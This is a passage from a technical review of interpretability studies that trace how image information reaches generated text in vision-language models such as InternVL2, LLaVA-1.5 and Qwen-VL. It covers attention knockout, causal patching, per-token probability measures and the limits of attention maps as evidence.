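InternVL2 averaged 0.4 when its generated words could draw only on the prompt tokens. Even harmless interventions scored only about 0.8, mainly because it is often unclear what counts as the same object, so 0.4 is about half of the practical maximum. The descriptions usually kept the main subject but lost the details. InternVL2 described a man in a US Marine Corps uniform as a person in a dark outfit, and his white cap as black. For a photograph of pigeons around a bagel, its description included one pigeon but not the bagel.

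When the prompt tokens could not attend to the image, the score fell to zero, even though the generated words could still attend to it. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens hold an essential summary of the image. The examples suggest a further reason for the zero. InternVL2 replied that it could not describe images, perhaps because nothing in the prompt's vectors indicated that there was an image to describe. LLaVA-1.5 did not refuse, but it invented a person wearing a tie for two of the three example photographs. For the third, which showed a cat in a sink, it described a cat on a table. The cat may have been a lucky guess, or the generated words may have got this information directly from the image tokens.

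Kaduri and colleagues also reused the prompt tokens for question answering. InternVL2 first processed each image with the prompt "describe the image". It then answered yes-or-no questions from the MME benchmark using only the prompt tokens, the image tokens that had received the most attention, or both.

| What the model could draw on | Tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1,695 | 84.8% |
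| Prompt tokens and top 5% of image tokens | 201 | 81.5% |
| Prompt tokens and top 2% of image tokens | 151 | 77.2% |
| Top 2% of image tokens | 91 | 62.4% |
| Prompt tokens | 60 | 61.0% |
| Written description, given to GPT-4 | 172 | 73.2% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent. With the prompt tokens alone, InternVL2 scored 73.5 per cent on questions about the type of scene but 46.7 per cent on both colours and counting. This fits with the prompt tokens holding a summary of the image that omits details. The written description also left out things that the model had represented. GPT-4, given the description, correctly answered 35.9 per cent of questions about celebrities, while InternVL2 scored 79.4 per cent with the prompt tokens and 5 per cent of the image tokens.

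### Which layers matter

In another experiment, Kaduri and colleagues left the early layers intact and blocked attention to the image from a chosen layer onwards. Blocking it after layer 40 of InternVL2's language model made almost no difference to the scores, which rose sharply as they allowed access through layers 20 to 40. When they allowed access only in those layers, about a quarter of the total, the scores were between 0.75 and 0.81, even when neither the prompt nor the generated words could attend to the image in any other layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important layers were 4 to 20, about half of the network.

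These results seem to conflict with those of Ghosh and colleagues, whose captions came close to the originals only when the image tokens stayed available until the later layers. This may be partly because Ghosh and colleagues compared the meaning and wording of whole captions, which can change even if the list of objects stays the same. They also asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for a summary, a caption and some reasoning before a final answer. Removing the image tokens early damaged the caption most and the summary least, which would make sense if a rough summary forms early and details arrive later.

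Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the models to reproduce their normal output without image tokens in the later layers. Captions then recovered well for most cutoff layers, but answers to questions about charts recovered less.

### Fetching the details

To study details, Kaduri and colleagues took objects that InternVL2 normally mentioned but left out when its generated words could not attend to the image. They outlined these objects in the photographs with a segmentation model and discarded poor outlines by hand, which left 231 objects in 68 images. They then checked where the model's attention peaked as it wrote the words for each object.

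In the middle layers, attention peaked on the object or within about one image token of it in almost 73 per cent of cases. In early and late layers, attention often concentrated on a few positions unrelated to the object. LLaVA-1.5 showed the same pattern for 115 objects.

The knockout shows that the model needed direct access to the image tokens to mention these objects, and the attention peaks suggest which tokens it used. Blocking only the tokens on the bagel, and checking whether only the bagel disappeared from the description, would have directly tested whether the model fetches details from particular regions.

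Other studies disagree about whether the information behind a caption's words comes from the matching parts of the image. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced paths from image patches to caption words and found that nouns and adjectives depended on a small subset of regions clearly related to their meaning. But *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the tokens with the greatest causal effect often lay outside the target region. Both findings could be true, since the encoder's attention can put information about an object into the vectors of distant patches.

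### How information reaches an answer

Unlike the prompt "describe the image", a question specifies what to look for before the model starts to answer. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced how image information reaches the answer to a question. They tested four LLaVA-family models on six types of question about photographs, using only questions that the models answered correctly. They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

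In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, image information reached the question tokens in two stages. Blocking their attention to the image around layers 0 to 4 lowered the answer's probability by about 60 per cent on average. Blocking it around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21 per cent for four of the six question types, and by less for the other two.

Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches showing objects named in the question from the others. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the early loss, and blocking the patches with the named objects accounted for most of the later loss. They conclude that the question's tokens first take in general content from the whole image and then the content relevant to the question. However, the other patches usually cover more of the picture, so part of the large early loss may come from blocking more tokens.

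The model forms its answer last, at the final position. Blocking attention from this position to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to 30 per cent, mainly in the middle layers, while blocking its attention to the image had little effect. Using the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found that the probability of the answer word rose from near zero to between 20 and 70 per cent around the middle of the network. The word was in lower case at that point, and later layers capitalised it.

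The 60 per cent loss in the earliest layers does not necessarily contradict Kaduri and colleagues' finding that the middle layers are enough for a description. An answer whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.36, a 60 per cent fall, may still be the most likely answer, and a list of objects changes only when the model writes different words. The studies also used different models.

### What a model can do and what it normally does

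Knockout shows whether a model can manage without a route, but the model may switch to another one when its usual route is blocked. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with causal patching, which replaces vectors instead of blocking attention. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question but different answers. They then copied some of the vectors from one run into the other and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other image's answer $\tilde{y}$:

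$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{original}}(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{other image}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{original}}(\tilde{y})}$$

A score of 1 means the copied vectors moved the prediction all the way to the other image's answer. In one test, Salazar and colleagues copied the question's vectors in every layer but did not change the image tokens, so the vectors and the tokens supported different answers. For photographs, the table compares the results with those of knockout.

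| Task | Answers that followed the question's vectors | Accuracy change, image blocked from final position | Accuracy change, image blocked from question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relative position of two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of an object in the picture | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

Patching shows that Qwen3-VL normally uses the direct route from the image tokens to the final position to name an object. Knockout alone would suggest that this route is unimportant for all three tasks. When it is blocked, the model can still get the object's name through the question's tokens. Salazar and colleagues confirmed that those tokens hold enough information by replacing the image with random noise and keeping only the question's vectors from the original run. The model still named the object correctly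 in 81.9 per cent of cases.

The usual route also depended on the wording of the task and the type of picture. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question's tokens to name objects. To give an object's position, it used the direct route for pictures of simple coloured shapes but the question's tokens for photographs.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar result for pictures with unexpected properties, such as a blue banana. Replacing only the text vectors changed 0 to 2 per cent of answers across nine models, while replacing only the image vectors produced most of the effect. In Qwen2-VL, replacing the image vectors produced only 70 per cent of the effect, so some of the relevant content had probably moved into the text vectors.

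None of these patching experiments tested captions, but they suggest interpreting Kaduri and colleagues' score of 0.4 more narrowly, as evidence that the prompt tokens contain enough information to name the main objects. The model may still normally get those names directly from the image tokens.

### Tracing captions word by word

Long captions need a different measure, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply. If every token in a 125-token text becomes 5 per cent less likely, the probability of the whole text falls by 99.8 per cent. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, therefore compared average probabilities per token:

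$$\Delta = 100 \cdot \frac{\hat{p}^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}$$

Here $p$ and $\hat{p}$ are the probabilities of the whole text before and after blocking attention, and $L$ is the text's length in tokens. In the example, $\Delta$ is −5 per cent.

Saporita and colleagues applied this measure to captions of 2,000 COCO images. They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, which brings in the image through separate cross-attention layers. In all three, the position predicting each word still took information directly from the image after most of the transfer from image to text was complete. In LLaVA-1.5, this direct flow declined in the last layers. In Zhang and colleagues' study of question answering, by contrast, the final position depended little on direct access to the image.

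They also measured how much individual words depended on the transfer of information from image to text. In LLaVA-1.5, blocking this transfer reduced the probability of "near" by 55 per cent and that of "of" by 2 per cent. The probability of "food" fell by only 1 per cent, because the word usually came after phrases such as "a plate of". In the other two models, "image" hardly depended on the picture because so many captions began with "The image".

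Saporita and colleagues conclude that words for relations and context depend strongly on visual content. This is plausible for "near", but the largest drop in LLaVA-1.5 was for "that", at 82 per cent, and "while" fell by 50 per cent. Such words often determine how a sentence continues, so their probabilities may fall because the model would now write a different sentence. The analysis also covered only frequent words, so it excluded many names of specific objects.

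As a model writes, it can come to rely more on its own earlier text and less on the image. According to *CRoPS* (2026), later parts of image descriptions depend mainly on the preceding text, and hallucinations become more frequent there. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that removing the image tokens after about 200 steps of written reasoning barely affected the accuracy of answers.

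The content of the text written so far may matter more than its length. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-32B count objects of a given colour while reasoning in writing. Blocking the image before the model had written down the colours reduced accuracy, but blocking it afterwards caused no measurable loss. Replacing the stored image vectors with those from a recoloured picture moved answers towards the new picture's count only when the swap came before the model had written down the colours. A model writing a description may similarly need the image for each new detail but not for repeating one it has already mentioned.

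A model can rely on the image to different degrees after the same text. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same first 64 tokens of an answer, with and without letting the question's tokens attend to the image. Blocking the image from then on lowered accuracy by 6 points when the question's tokens had attended to it and by 14 points when they had not. The text was the same, so the difference must lie in the vectors that the model had computed for the question and those 64 tokens.

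### Why an attention map is weak evidence

An attention map shows how much weight a word gives to each part of the image. But the effect also depends on what the model receives from each position. For a single attention head, one of the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer, the update at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is the content received from it, and $W_O$ is a matrix that converts this content for the next step. Suppose one image token has a weight of 0.60 and contributes a vector of length 0.1 after conversion, while another has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4. (These numbers are invented.) The first adds an update of length 0.06 and the second one of 0.20, although the map would show the first as 12 times as important. A large update can also be uninformative if it is the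 same for every picture, as with attention sinks.

In InternVL2, the prompt tokens made up less than 5 per cent of all tokens but received over 60 per cent of the generated words' attention. That share alone did not show whether they held a summary of the image or were merely attention sinks, which receive attention that has little effect on the output. Knockout experiments showed that they held image content, though some of the attention they received may still have had no effect.

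Low attention to the image also does not mean that the image has little influence. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention from the generated words to the image tokens, the descriptions still included many of the main objects because the image information reached the generated words through the prompt tokens.

Attention can still help identify which image tokens to test. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) established that attention mattered in LLaVA-1.5-7B by blocking it. Stopping text from attending to low-attention image tokens had little effect on the model's performance, while blocking high-attention ones reduced it considerably.

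### Attention heads in BLIP and LLaVA

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, tested which attention heads matter in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in BLIP, an older model whose text network receives the image through cross-attention. They asked two-choice questions about pairs of images that differed mainly in one respect, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass. They copied each head's output from the run with the correct image into the run with the other image, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. Earlier work had corrupted images with random noise, but the same kind of test on BLIP with noise highlighted only the last feed-forward layers and missed the middle ones.

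Golovanevsky and colleagues identified three cross-attention heads in BLIP that mattered across tasks and examined their attention maps. One head linked a word to the patches showing the object it named, and could locate the mouth in a photograph of an angry face. Another usually directed attention away from the named object. The third reduced attention to patches that had very high weights but little useful content. In LLaVA, all the heads that mattered across tasks and for both images and text had only this third function, so Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not link words to image regions.

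That conclusion is probably too broad. They examined attention from the marker that opens the model's reply in LLaVA, but from the answer word in the question in BLIP. According to Zhang and colleagues, much of LLaVA's image content passes through the question's tokens, so heads that link words to regions may operate at those tokens. Kaduri and colleagues also found that attention from LLaVA's generated words peaked near the objects those words named. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) reports heads that reliably focus on image tokens, in layers that vary between models, and *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that a few heads are enough to locate objects.

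### Collecting content and making it usable

In a LLaVA-type model, the language model clearly does some of the work that tracing reveals. Its attention writes an image summary into the prompt tokens and selects the content relevant to a question. The encoder can't do either because it never receives the prompt.

Tracing is less informative about whether the encoder or the language model made that content usable. When InternVL2 retrieves information about the bagel between layers 20 and 40, the image tokens have already passed through the encoder and about 20 layers of the language model. The encoder may have supplied a vector that already represented a bagel, or the language model may have produced one in its early layers. Blocking access to the token would remove the bagel from the description in both cases. Ghosh and colleagues' test with less processed image tokens distinguishes these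 possibilities better, and it suggests that much of the general content was usable early.

Tracing the same routes with different encoders would also help, but Zhang and colleagues' four models all had the same CLIP encoder. The route may reveal little about the quality of the information it carries. When Saporita and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to questions about text in images, they found the same patterns of information flow in both. If an encoder confused bagels with doughnuts, the wrong word could therefore reach the description by the same route as the right one.
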